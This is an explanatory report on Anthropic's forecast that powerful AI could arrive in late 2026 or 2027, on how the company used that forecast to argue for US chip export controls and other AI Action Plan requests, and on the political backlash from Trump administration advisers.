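# Anthropic's 2026–2027 forecast of powerful AI in US policy submissions, and the political backlash

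## What did Anthropic forecast, and who argued over it in Washington?

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of AI models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, founded it with colleagues who had left OpenAI at the end of 2020. Early in 2025, the new Trump administration asked the public what to include in its national AI Action Plan. Anthropic responded on 6 March with a ten-page letter to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The letter forecast that "powerful AI" could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027 and asked the government to prepare, among other things by tightening the limits on chip sales to China. Figures in the administration later accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win rules that would favour it. Anthropic rejected the charge, and the dispute was still going on, in a different form, at the end of 2026.

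### What Anthropic means by powerful AI

In the letter, Anthropic (2025) gave powerful AI four properties:

- Its intellectual abilities match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering.
- It can use every interface open to a person who does digital work: text, sound and video, mouse and keyboard, the internet.
- It can reason through a complex task on its own for hours, days or even weeks, and it asks for clarification when it needs to, as a capable employee would.
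- It can act on the physical world through digital connections, by controlling laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools.

Anthropic used "powerful AI" to mean something like an extraordinarily able remote worker, who could take an assignment and return with the result the following week. A chatbot that could answer any chemistry exam question would not meet that description.

The list goes back to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's October 2024 essay on the good that AI might do in medicine, poor countries and elsewhere. The essay gives six properties and sets the bar somewhat higher. Its system does digital work better than the most capable people in the world and is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, while the letter to OSTP requires only that the system match one. Two of the six properties are missing from the letter. The first is that the chips used to train a model can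 then run millions of copies of it, each at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. The second is that the copies can take on separate tasks or work together as people do.

Amodei summed up all six as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a datacenter being a building full of networked computers. The geniuses are the copies of the model, and their number depends on how many chips the owner has. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei asked readers to imagine the country as 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman. Anthropic kept the phrase in its letter to OSTP but left the copies and their speed out of the list. The difference may be small in practice, because companies already run many copies of their models at once. It still matters for checking whether the forecast has come true, because someone could declare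 the letter's version of powerful AI achieved some time before Amodei's version.

Amodei did not expect such a country to remake the world in a week, because cells take time to grow, clinical trials take time to run, and some problems lack data that intelligence can't replace. He thought it equally implausible that intelligence beyond the human level would add very little. Most of the essay is about the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, and only a few lines are about when it will arrive.

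### How firm was the date?

Powerful AI might arrive "as early as 2026", Amodei wrote in those lines, but he added that "there are also ways it could take much longer". He granted that many people doubt it will come soon and that some doubt it will come at all. Then he put the matter aside and assumed, for the sake of the essay, that it would arrive reasonably soon. So 2026 was the early end of a range to which he gave no late end. At least one outlet noticed: The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* took the caveat as an admission that he had no clear timeline either. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a term that Amodei dislikes and avoids.)

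Amodei was more definite three months later, when he wrote about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quoted him as writing that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". In a public summary of the March letter, Anthropic cited "Machines of Loving Grace" for the expectation that powerful AI "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", which is much firmer than Amodei's own sentence in that essay.

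Amodei expressed more doubt when he spoke at length. Soon after Anthropic submitted the letter, he appeared at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign-policy think tank. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he expected models at the level of Nobel Prize winners in two, three, "maybe four years", and put his confidence at 70 or 80 percent. Four years from early 2025 would be 2029. He also said progress might stop within months, in which case people would spend the next ten years laughing at him. In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away" but also considerably further out. He never quite gave up the caveat, but its prominence varies a lot between documents, so critics and defenders who quote "the forecast" need to specify which version they mean.

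The forecast date affects which administration is responsible for powerful AI and which measures can be ready in time. Trump's second term ends in January 2029, so a system that arrives in 2027 falls to his administration, and Anthropic told OSTP that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration". Had the company named 2035, an official could reasonably have left the matter to a successor. Power plants and transmission lines take years to approve and build, so Anthropic's proposed target of 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027 made sense only if agencies started at once. A government team that tests AI models needs staff, security clearances and secure computers before it can judge anything. Restrictions on chip sales slow the other side down, which matters most if the decisive systems appear before it catches up. But a measure justified mainly by urgency looks weaker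 each time the forecast date is pushed back.

### Chips, the Commerce Department and Nvidia

Much of the argument was about *compute*, or computing power, which in practice means the number and quality of the chips a company can use to train and run its models. Amodei, who helped build OpenAI's early language models, told the CFR audience that he and his OpenAI colleagues had noticed that fairly simple training methods produced systems that were better at all kinds of mental work when given more computation and data. Techniques improve and the price of a given level of ability falls, but he argued that at any moment, whoever spends more on chips gets the better model.

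This explains the interest in export controls, which are government rules that forbid the sale of certain goods to certain countries or require a licence for it. The United States applies them to advanced AI chips and the machines that make chips, mainly to keep both from China. The Commerce Department writes the rules, and its Bureau of Industry and Security enforces them. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, the department issued the Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Most developed countries were in the top tier, and countries such as China and Russia were in the bottom one. Countries in the middle tier could buy chips up to a cap, or more if the companies hosting the chips gave security guarantees.

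The Commerce Department also housed the AI Safety Institute, which tested models from Anthropic and other companies for national security risks, so two of Anthropic's main requests, on chips and on testing, concerned the same department. Anthropic had some reason to hope that officials there would consider them. Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee to run Commerce, had told senators in January 2025 that DeepSeek worried him and had suggested stronger export controls, according to Maginative's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek's Advances "Expected"*.

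Nvidia, the California company that designs the leading AI chips, stood to lose sales. Anthropic estimated in its letter that 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $40 million. At that price a million chips would cost about $23.5 billion, and Amodei spoke of keeping "millions" of powerful chips out of China. Michael Froman, the Council's president, raised a strategic objection with Amodei at the CFR event. Countries that cannot buy freely from America, he said, may turn to China, which would then run the AI infrastructure of much of the world. Amodei replied that Huawei, the main Chinese producer, was about four years behind Nvidia and might need ten or twenty to close the gap. Amodei also had a commercial interest in the controls, because they would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

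### Anthropic and the White House

Amodei was the company's main voice throughout. *Anthropic's CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*, from OODA Loop, noted that he had already argued for stronger chip controls before the DeepSeek essay, in an op-ed with Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser. Jack Clark, a co-founder, also spoke for Anthropic on policy. Tarun Chhabra joined its policy staff after serving as a national security official under Biden, and opponents criticized the hire. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, a column hostile to the company, listed it as part of a years-long campaign to influence AI regulation. Wilcox also pointed to the business interest that critics mention most. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while anyone may download and run an open-weight model, so rules that burden open-weight developers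 could help Anthropic's sales.

OSTP formally received the letter, but the best-known opponent in government was David Sacks. Trump chose him in December 2024 as White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, an informal title for an adviser with a broad remit. Sacks, a partner at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded in 2017, held the post as a special government employee, a status that limits a person to 130 days of work in twelve months. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*, said he had presided over a loosening of the Biden-era limits on chip shipments to China. He left the post in March 2026 but was still co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers when he attacked Amodei's ideas for federal oversight that August. Sriram Krishnan, another White House AI adviser, shaped the AI Action Plan. Constantin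 (2026), in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, reported that Krishnan would leave at the end of June 2026 to start an outside institution for AI policy.

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account of Sacks, repeats the accusation in the same words. Regulatory capture means that regulation comes to serve the firms it should restrain. It need not involve bribery or even bad faith. A large company can support an expensive testing requirement because it can afford the tests and a start-up cannot. The accusation is thus partly independent of the forecast, because whether Anthropic is right about 2027 doesn't settle whether it would profit from the rules it wants.

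Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress could pass an AI statute that bars the states from going further, which would spare companies from following fifty different sets of state rules but would also cancel any stricter ones. It could instead set a minimum and let the states add to it. Amodei asked for such a minimum in November 2026, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

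### Timeline, October 2024 to December 2026

- October 2024: Amodei publishes "Machines of Loving Grace".
- January 2025: The Commerce Department issues the Diffusion Rule. Later in the month Amodei responds to DeepSeek's new model with an essay in favour of chip controls.
- 6 March 2025: Anthropic sends OSTP its recommendations for the AI Action Plan.
- July 2025: The Trump administration publishes the plan.
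- October 2025: Sacks accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering and regulatory capture.
- 26 January 2026: Amodei publishes "The Adolescence of Technology". Fortune (2026) reports his warning to US policymakers that powerful AI may be the most serious national security threat in a century.
- 26 March 2026: Sacks steps down as AI czar. Krishnan's departure is due three months later.
- September 2026: Amodei calls for slower AI development in "We Must Pace the Frontier". Late in the month he dines privately with Trump, who had rejected the safeguards he wanted, as CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* relates. Anthropic, Nvidia and four other companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls.
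- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading after a public offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines five principles for a federal AI law. Anthropic postpones the training of its next model by at least six weeks.
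- 3 December 2026: Administration officials meet the accord's signatories, who agree to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

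## How did the forecast support the case for chip controls after DeepSeek?

On 6 January 2025, two weeks before Trump's second inauguration, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) tied the forecast to a demand for tighter chip controls in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*. They wrote that by 2027 the leading companies' AI would "likely be smarter than Nobel Prize winners" in most of science and engineering. They warned that China was using shell companies to set up data centers in countries that could still import American chips, and proposed supplying data centers in such countries only if the operators met verifiable security standards and promised not to help China's AI efforts. They also wanted Washington to track exported chips and keep the largest data centers in the United States or with its closest partners.

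The chief executive of ASML, the largest maker of chip-making machines, had said that restrictions on those machines would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West in high-end chips. Amodei and Pottinger thought the next four years would matter most, because gains in AI build on one another and whoever advanced furthest would be much stronger for decades. If they were right, even a 10-year delay would outlast the period that mattered most.

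DeepSeek's releases then made the chip controls look either easy to evade or pointless. Its V3 model came close to American models on some important tasks, and the company said it cost about $6 million to train. R1, a version with extra training in step-by-step reasoning, followed in January 2025, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 percent. Within days, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the releases made the controls more important. To support this, he had to show that DeepSeek's low cost was ordinary and that access to chips would still determine who built powerful AI.

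### How cheap was DeepSeek's model?

Amodei began with scaling laws, which he later described to the CFR audience, and illustrated them with round numbers. A $1 million model might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. If an improvement in methods or hardware doubles what a dollar buys, the 40 percent model costs $5 million. He argued that companies still spend $10 million or more, because a better model is worth so much to them.

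Amodei guessed that the price of a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, his main point of comparison, 9 to 12 months before he wrote. Over that time, an equally good model would become 2.8 to 4 times cheaper (4^0.75 ≈ 2.8), which he gave as 3–4 times. He judged V3 worse than the American models by a factor of about two, meaning that a company could reach V3's level for half the money needed to match them. Four times two is eight, so V3 would be "on trend" at an eighth of their cost.

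Eight is the top of the range. DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December, and Amodei compared it with American models 7 to 10 months older. If costs fall fourfold a year, that gap gives a factor of 2.2 to 3.2, or 4.5 to 6.3 after the doubling for quality. Amodei didn't give the actual ratio, saying only that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". At $30 million, Sonnet cost five times as much as V3, and at $50 million a little over eight times. V3 is therefore roughly on the fourfold trend. These numbers give less support to Amodei's further remark that DeepSeek was probably not even on trend. The result also depends heavily on the fourfold rate. In 2020 his team had estimated a yearly gain of only 1.68 times, from better algorithms alone. At that rate V3 should have been about three times cheaper than Sonnet, and DeepSeek would have beaten the trend comfortably.

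The figures in the essay differ a lot in how well anyone could check them:

| Figure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the cost of a given ability | about 4x | Amodei's guess |
| Training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | a few tens of millions of dollars | Inside knowledge, exact number withheld |
| Training cost of V3 | $6 million | DeepSeek's paper, which Amodei took at face value |
| Allowance for V3's lower quality | about 2x | Amodei's judgment, which he called generous to DeepSeek |
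| DeepSeek's stock of chips | 50,000 | Report by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, unconfirmed |
| Cost of that stock | about $1 billion | Amodei's order-of-magnitude estimate |
| Chips needed for powerful AI | millions | Amodei's projection, given without a derivation |

The $6 million paid for one training run. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. At $1 billion in total, they cost $20,000 each, and a million would cost about $20 billion at that price. Amodei guessed that the large American companies had only two or three times as many chips as DeepSeek, so he thought the company was not poor and did not show that a small budget is enough.

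### From a date to a policy

Amodei's case for the controls then runs as follows:

1. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars to make.
2. It is "most likely to happen in 2026-2027".
3. Several American companies will have the chips by then.
4. China will not be making competitive chips of its own by then.
5. Only well-enforced export controls can therefore stop China from getting millions of chips.
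6. So the controls, more than anything else, will decide whether China has such AI at the same time as the United States.

The case for chip controls depends on China being unable to make enough good chips of its own, but Amodei addressed this only in a footnote quoting the op-ed. If Huawei could supply millions of good chips by 2027, China could get the chips it needed despite a ban on Nvidia's.

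Amodei called the two outcomes a unipolar and a bipolar world. In the unipolar world, only the United States and its allies have powerful AI, at least for a time. He thought this temporary lead could become lasting, because AI systems can help build better AI systems. In the bipolar world, the United States and China both have powerful AI, and Amodei did not expect a stable balance. He thought China could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses and, with its industrial base, might take a commanding lead in everything. He gave this claim very little space, although it is the main reason for alarm about a bipolar world. A reader who expects two equally armed powers to deter each other could accept all his arithmetic about chips and still find that world tolerable.

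The prediction about American supply has held up. By the end of 2025, Anthropic alone was using computing power equal to roughly 1.2 million H100s, according to ChinaTalk's November 2026 analysis *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

### What if powerful AI came in 2035?

In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, Amodei used the forecast to answer the standard objection to export controls. The host, Jordan Schneider, raised Nvidia's argument that the fewer chips America sells to China, the more customers Huawei gets. Amodei said this was probably correct over 10 to 15 years, and that China would probably catch up. But he said policy should target the critical period, which he put at "2026, 2027, or at the latest, 2030", and he called anything 10 to 15 years away "almost irrelevant".

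If he is right and powerful AI arrives in 2027, China will have only the chips it has bought, smuggled, rented or made on existing production lines. Each Nvidia chip that America withholds in 2025 or 2026 would leave China with less computing power in 2027, and a factory that Beijing plans in response would open too late. If powerful AI instead arrives in 2035, withholding a chip in 2025 would have gained little, because the chip would be ten years old and nearly worthless by then. Huawei, meanwhile, would have had a decade of customers who could not buy from Nvidia. ASML's estimate, counted from January 2025, implies that China would catch up between 2035 and 2040.

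Later estimates of China's progress vary widely. A July 2026 Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, draws on the Wall Street Journal and cites analysts who think China needs at least ten years, and possibly fifty, to match today's best lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. In the same report, DeepSeek's more hopeful founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that Chinese AI chips were only two years behind, that the problem was factory capacity, and that the shortage should ease significantly in about five years. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had a prototype of an advanced lithography machine. According to vc.ru's *Китайские компании при поддержке властей намерены увеличить выпуск передовых чипов*, the government wanted working chips from it in 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 more likely.

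Most of these estimates support chip controls even if powerful AI arrives in 2030 rather than 2027. Bernstein, a research firm, put China's AI computing power in 2025 at 14 percent of America's and expected it still to be far behind in 2030, 聯合新聞網 reported. If powerful AI arrives in 2035, the case for banning chip sales is much weaker. The case for banning sales of chip-making machines weakens less, because China's lag in manufacturing is largely due to its inability to buy them.

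### Do better methods reduce the need for chips?

Amodei acknowledged that DeepSeek's engineers had found real savings, but argued that even with further savings China would still need millions of chips to keep up. American companies would discover or adopt the same methods and apply them to much larger budgets, so their advantage in chips would remain. He also considered R1 a poor guide to what would follow. The technique behind it, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems (training by trial and reward), was so new that raising the spending on it from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. Several companies could afford that, but far fewer would be able to keep up once spending reached hundreds of millions.

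Events in China in late 2026 mostly support his argument. DeepSeek limited the length of documents its chatbot would read because it was moving chips over to training, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times ran as *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, stopped taking new subscribers shortly after it released its Kimi K3 model in July. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are among the best in the world at training models efficiently, but their engineers told the Journal that shortages of computing power had repeatedly slowed their research.

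Even if more chips always give a better model, it doesn't follow that powerful AI takes millions of them. Amodei projected that threshold from the trend. If the true number is lower, a country with fewer chips could also build powerful AI, though later.

### Smuggled and rented chips

SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek had a mix of three Nvidia chips, the H100, H800 and H20. Amodei saw this mix as a sign that the export controls were working, because a company free to choose would have bought only H100s. The chips were also an argument against the controls, since some seemed to have arrived illegally. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the H100s, perhaps 10,000 of them, must have been smuggled or bought through a shell company abroad. DeepSeek had probably bought its H800s before the United States banned them in October 2023. The H20s were still legal, and he wanted them banned too.

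His main reply concerned scale. The controls were never meant to stop a few tens of thousands of chips, he wrote, and a billion dollars of trade is possible to hide, while $10 billion is hard to hide and $100 billion harder. At DeepSeek's prices a million chips would cost $20 billion, which is on the difficult side of his line. (To ChinaTalk he put a million chips at "approaching 100 billion", a figure that fits several million chips, or much dearer ones, better than one million Hoppers.)

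Smugglers have since come closer to that line than he seems to have expected. According to ChinaTalk, Megaspeed, a company under criminal investigation in the United States, reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the company had arranged for billions of dollars' worth to go to China. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, an analysis from December 2026, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, that smuggled chips made up about a fifth of China's computing power.

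Chinese companies also rented chips in other countries, which was legal for most of the period. Amodei had been less worried about this because, he told ChinaTalk, a company that owns chips can train model after model, while the United States can cut off rented chips at once. He thought large-scale renting had to stop only "before we get to the end of this". ChinaTalk estimates that by November 2026 rented chips supplied a third of the computing power that Chinese developers could use for their most advanced models. That third was equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, which implies a total of around 3.6 million. ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative, but if they are roughly right, China did get its millions of chips, measured in the H100s of early 2025.

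Amodei could fairly answer that he meant millions of chips per company, and that China's chips were spread across many companies. He could add that he had asked for well-enforced controls. The Commerce Department issued its rule against large-scale renting abroad on 16 November 2026, when the first of his two forecast years was almost over, so the policy he described had never really been in force. But if powerful AI was two years away and the government needed nearly two years to close a known gap, the short timeline was also a reason to doubt that controls could work in time.

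### Huawei's output

*Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, cites a long record of export controls that led buyers to look elsewhere and other countries to develop their own versions. Examples include controls on night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption. Inferior products find a market when better ones are unavailable. Amodei and Pottinger had already answered this objection, arguing that other countries had a reason to accept American terms because American chips were better, and that Huawei could not even meet demand at home.

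Since then China has switched to its own chips quickly. Huawei held a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, about double its share two years earlier, and the Swiss bank UBS thinks domestic makers could supply nearly 90 percent in 2028, Hindustan Times reported. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company's share had fallen to zero, according to *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, May 2026). The extent of the American controls' role in this shift is disputed. Beijing had its own reasons for switching, and it has in effect blocked imports of the H200, a chip that Washington approved for sale. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, told the Wall Street Journal that China's leaders had already decided they could not depend on foreign technology, in which case selling more chips would not have kept the customers.

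Even a large share of the Chinese market amounts to little computing power. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that the number of chips multiplied by their quality is what matters. According to figures relayed by 聯合新聞網, Huawei expected to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, and Nvidia's best chip is roughly four times as powerful as Huawei's best. Huawei's 2026 output would therefore equal fewer than 400,000 of Nvidia's top chips. City Journal's *Trump’s Misguided Chips Deal With China*, an opinion piece from September 2025, put Nvidia's planned 2026 production at more than 10 million chips. By this comparison, Huawei's output comes to a few percent of Nvidia's, though this slightly understates Huawei's relative output because not all of Nvidia's chips are top models.

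This evidence suggests that the objection is right about the direction of change but overestimated how fast China would move. Amodei's argument depended only on the speed. The test is whether a Chinese company can train a leading model entirely on domestic chips, which DeepSeek was attempting with its V5 model on Huawei's hardware. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, called 2027 "a critical year" for that question in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expected the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, and China's industry to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later. Whether that trade-off is good for the United States depends on when powerful AI arrives.

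### How long a lead, and what for?

The hope that a lead would become permanent is the weakest part of the essay, and Amodei hedged it. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the race has no finish line because leads on AI benchmarks "flip monthly and confer no durable advantage". It says the long-term value lies in widespread use and in products built on AI, areas where China competes well.

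Amodei told ChinaTalk that a lead of more than two years was not feasible and that the United States should aim for two, a more modest goal than the word "unipolar" suggests. He wanted the time partly for safety. If the two countries are level, he argued, neither can slow down to check what it has built without risking falling behind, but a country two years ahead can use six months of that lead to make its systems safe. He also hoped to negotiate international rules from a position of strength, which he thought worth attempting although he doubted China would agree to much, and to rent AI to China for medicine and energy while blocking military uses. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues, however, that the American approach risks conflict with China and could upend progress towards a global framework for AI safety.

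Estimates of the gap are far below two years. In January 2025, Amodei put DeepSeek 7 to 10 months behind US models. In late 2026 the usual estimate was about six months, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* gives a range of three to six months, which could increase to nine. The gap did not grow during almost two years of controls, though no one knows how small it would have been without them.

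One reason is that chips are not the only way to catch up. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress calculation that a sixteenfold American advantage in training compute should give a lead of about 13 months, but that the actual lead was about 6.5. (At Amodei's figure of a fourfold yearly gain, efficiency alone would take two years to make up a factor of sixteen. Thirteen months is plausible if the country behind also keeps adding chips.) The institute attributed the difference to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had traced nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges with Claude to Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and other Chinese developers, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. Models can also be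 stolen, and Amodei conceded to ChinaTalk that keeping the best ones from foreign spies for two years would be "quite challenging". Export controls do little to prevent distillation or theft, although anyone who wants to run a copied model for millions of users still needs the chips.

Anthropic has since moved the period it describes as decisive. Its policy paper *2028* (May 2026) sets out two scenarios for 2028 and warns that there is "only a limited period of time" to set the terms of the competition. In a passage quoted by HODL FM, the company wrote that a lead of 12 to 24 months might still be possible if the United States and its allies tightened the chip controls and stopped distillation.

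## Which requests in the 2025 AI Action Plan submission depended on the date?

Anthropic's March 2025 letter to OSTP made requests in six areas: chip controls, government testing of AI models, security at AI laboratories, electricity, the use of AI in federal agencies, and economic statistics. Anthropic gave the forecast on the second page, before all the requests, and argued that the government should be ready with "ambitious policy responses". Some of the requests depended heavily on the forecast's date, while others would have made sense without one.

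The letter had plenty of company. NITRD, the federal computing-research programme that collected the comments with OSTP, published 10,068 responses.

### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic first asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute and to have its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), develop tests for national security risks with the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and the AI companies. The work would need classified computers and staff who understood both AI and national security. Most of the evidence for this request came from existing models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the month before, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development. DeepSeek's R1 answered most of Anthropic's questions about biological weapons, even when their wording made a malicious purpose clear. Anthropic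 thought the law should require companies to run such tests if there was evidence of critical risks, but the government first needed a way to gather that evidence.

Anthropic wanted to stop sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had introduced in 2024 for Chinese customers. The H20 is weaker than the H100 for initially training a model but very good at generating text. That matters for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempted answers.

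Anthropic made two further requests to limit smuggling through other countries. First, it wanted any country with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 American chips. The country would have to align its export controls with American ones, act against smuggling to China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. Second, Anthropic wanted fewer chip orders to be exempt from review. Under the Diffusion Rule, a buyer in a middle-tier country could order just under 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a licence, and the order didn't count towards any cap. Thirty such orders would come to about 50,000 chips and $1.2 billion. Anthropic didn't propose a new limit and wanted the government's End-User Review Committee to set one. It also asked for more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security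 to enforce the rules.

The requests on laboratory security followed from those on chips, because stealing a frontier model gives a country the product of chips that Washington has tried to withhold from it. Anthropic asked for classified channels between AI companies and the intelligence agencies, faster security clearances for company staff, and NIST standards for protecting the computer clusters that train and run models. It also wanted intelligence on foreign AI development to become a top priority.

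In the letter, Anthropic projected that training a single frontier model would require clusters drawing about five gigawatts by 2027. It proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by then. That would be enough for ten such training runs at once if none of the power went to running finished models for customers, which Anthropic said would also need a lot of power. It did not break down the 50 gigawatts by use. To reach the target, it proposed that agencies speed up permits and transmission lines and consider contributing federal money and land. Anthropic warned that American developers might otherwise have to move abroad, perhaps to authoritarian countries with cheap energy.

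Anthropic proposed that the federal government find every case in which its employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to that work. Its examples included tax processing, veterans' health care and the backlogs at the Social Security Administration. Anthropic sells such systems, so it stood to gain directly. It also wanted better statistics on AI's economic effects, and suggested questions about AI in the American Time Use Survey, more detail on AI and on workers' tasks in the Annual Business Survey, and a study of how AI might change the tax base.

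### How strongly did Anthropic state the date?

The letter's main statement of the forecast is that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". This means only that Anthropic thought powerful AI could arrive in those years and did not expect it sooner, so the statement would still be true if it arrived in 2032. A critic could object only that the chance of arrival by 2027 had been too small to base policy on, and Anthropic did not estimate that chance.

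In its web post about the letter, Anthropic wrote "we expect" and narrowed the period to late 2026 or early 2027. This is a claim about what will probably happen, so the company will have been wrong if no system meets the four-part definition by the summer of 2027.

The opening and closing pages of the letter contain another version of the forecast, in which powerful AI technology "will be built during this Administration". That moves the deadline to January 2029, almost two years later than in the web post. Anthropic stated this without a hedge at the start of the letter but added "we believe" in the conclusion. The unhedged version is more certain than Amodei was in person that spring, when his estimate at the CFR left a 20 to 30 percent chance that Nobel-level models would take more than about four years. The forecast is also vague about what will arrive. Anthropic wrote "powerful AI technology"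 at the start and "extremely powerful AI technology" at the end, and it tied neither phrase explicitly to its definition. In January 2029 it could argue that a model well short of the Nobel standard qualifies.

Anthropic based its request for testing on a more modest prediction, that AI would advance dramatically "over the next 2-4 years", especially in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. This prediction could come true even if the main forecast failed, because a model can become dangerous in those two areas without matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines.

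Some early coverage used the firmer wording. *What AI companies want from Trump*, an issue of the weekly AI policy newsletter Transformer, quoted the web post's "we expect" as if it came from the letter. In *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, a report for the news site Semafor, Jones (2025) wrote that Amodei expected powerful AI to "reach consumers as early as next year". This combines the web post's "expect" with the letter's "as soon as", and adds consumers, whom Anthropic had not mentioned.

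How firm the forecast has to be depends on the request. Suppose a measure brings a benefit B if powerful AI arrives early and a net cost C if it arrives late, and p is the probability that it arrives early. The measure is worth taking if

p × B > (1 − p) × C.

If B and C are equal, p has to be more than one half, and the government needs a forecast worded something like the web post's "we expect". If B is ten times C, p only has to be just over 9 percent (1/11), and a forecast that says "could" is enough. Testing capacity is close to the second case, since a government that builds it too early wastes some money on salaries and computers. The H20 ban is harder to place. If powerful AI arrives late, C includes Nvidia's lost sales and Huawei's extra customers, and people who disagree about how much those matter will need different values of p.

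### The requests under three arrival dates

The table shows this report's own assessment, not Anthropic's, of each request if powerful AI arrives in 2027, 2029 or 2035. It assumes that agencies began work in 2025.

| Request | Arrival in 2027 | Arrival in 2029 | Arrival in 2035 | If the date slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal capacity to test models | Vital, with about two years to build it | Vital, with time to build it | Useful against biological and cyber risks from weaker models | Stays worthwhile |
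| Ban on H20 sales to China | Strongest case | Useful, though the chips are ageing | The chips are nearly worthless and Huawei has gained customers | Fails |
| Agreements with countries that host over 50,000 chips | Useful if diplomats finish in time | Useful | Useful only with a new threshold | Loses urgency |
| Limit below 1,700 H100s for orders without review | Useful at once | Useful | The H100 is obsolete, so the figure means little | Fails in this form |
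| More money for export enforcement | Useful | Useful | Useful for any export control | Stays worthwhile |
| Laboratory security | Urgent, and new standards may come too late | Worthwhile | Worthwhile, though early models are no longer worth stealing | Stays worthwhile |
| Faster permits and transmission lines | Too late for most long lines | Partly in time | In time | Stays worthwhile |
| 50 additional gigawatts by 2027 | Justified but very hard to reach | Could slip by up to two years | No reason for this deadline | Deadline fails |
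| AI in federal agencies | Useful with existing models | The same | The same | Never needed the date |
| New economic statistics | About two years of earlier data for comparison | About four years | About ten years | Loses urgency |

The H20 ban depends on the date more than any other request in the letter, because the withheld chips would soon be obsolete. Anthropic defended export controls as a way to slow adversaries' development of powerful AI, and that argument depends on powerful AI arriving while the chips are still useful. One could also defend the ban without the forecast, for instance because the Chinese military can use the chips for today's AI.

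An early date makes the request for electricity more urgent but also harder to meet. OpenAI (2025), in its submission to OSTP, noted that transmission lines can take ten years or more to complete. A line that a utility began to plan in March 2025 might therefore open in 2035, far too late if Anthropic's forecast is right, though early enough for sceptics who expect powerful AI much later. To add 50 gigawatts by 2027, the industry would have to rely mostly on power plants beside data centers, spare capacity in the existing grid and projects already under way.

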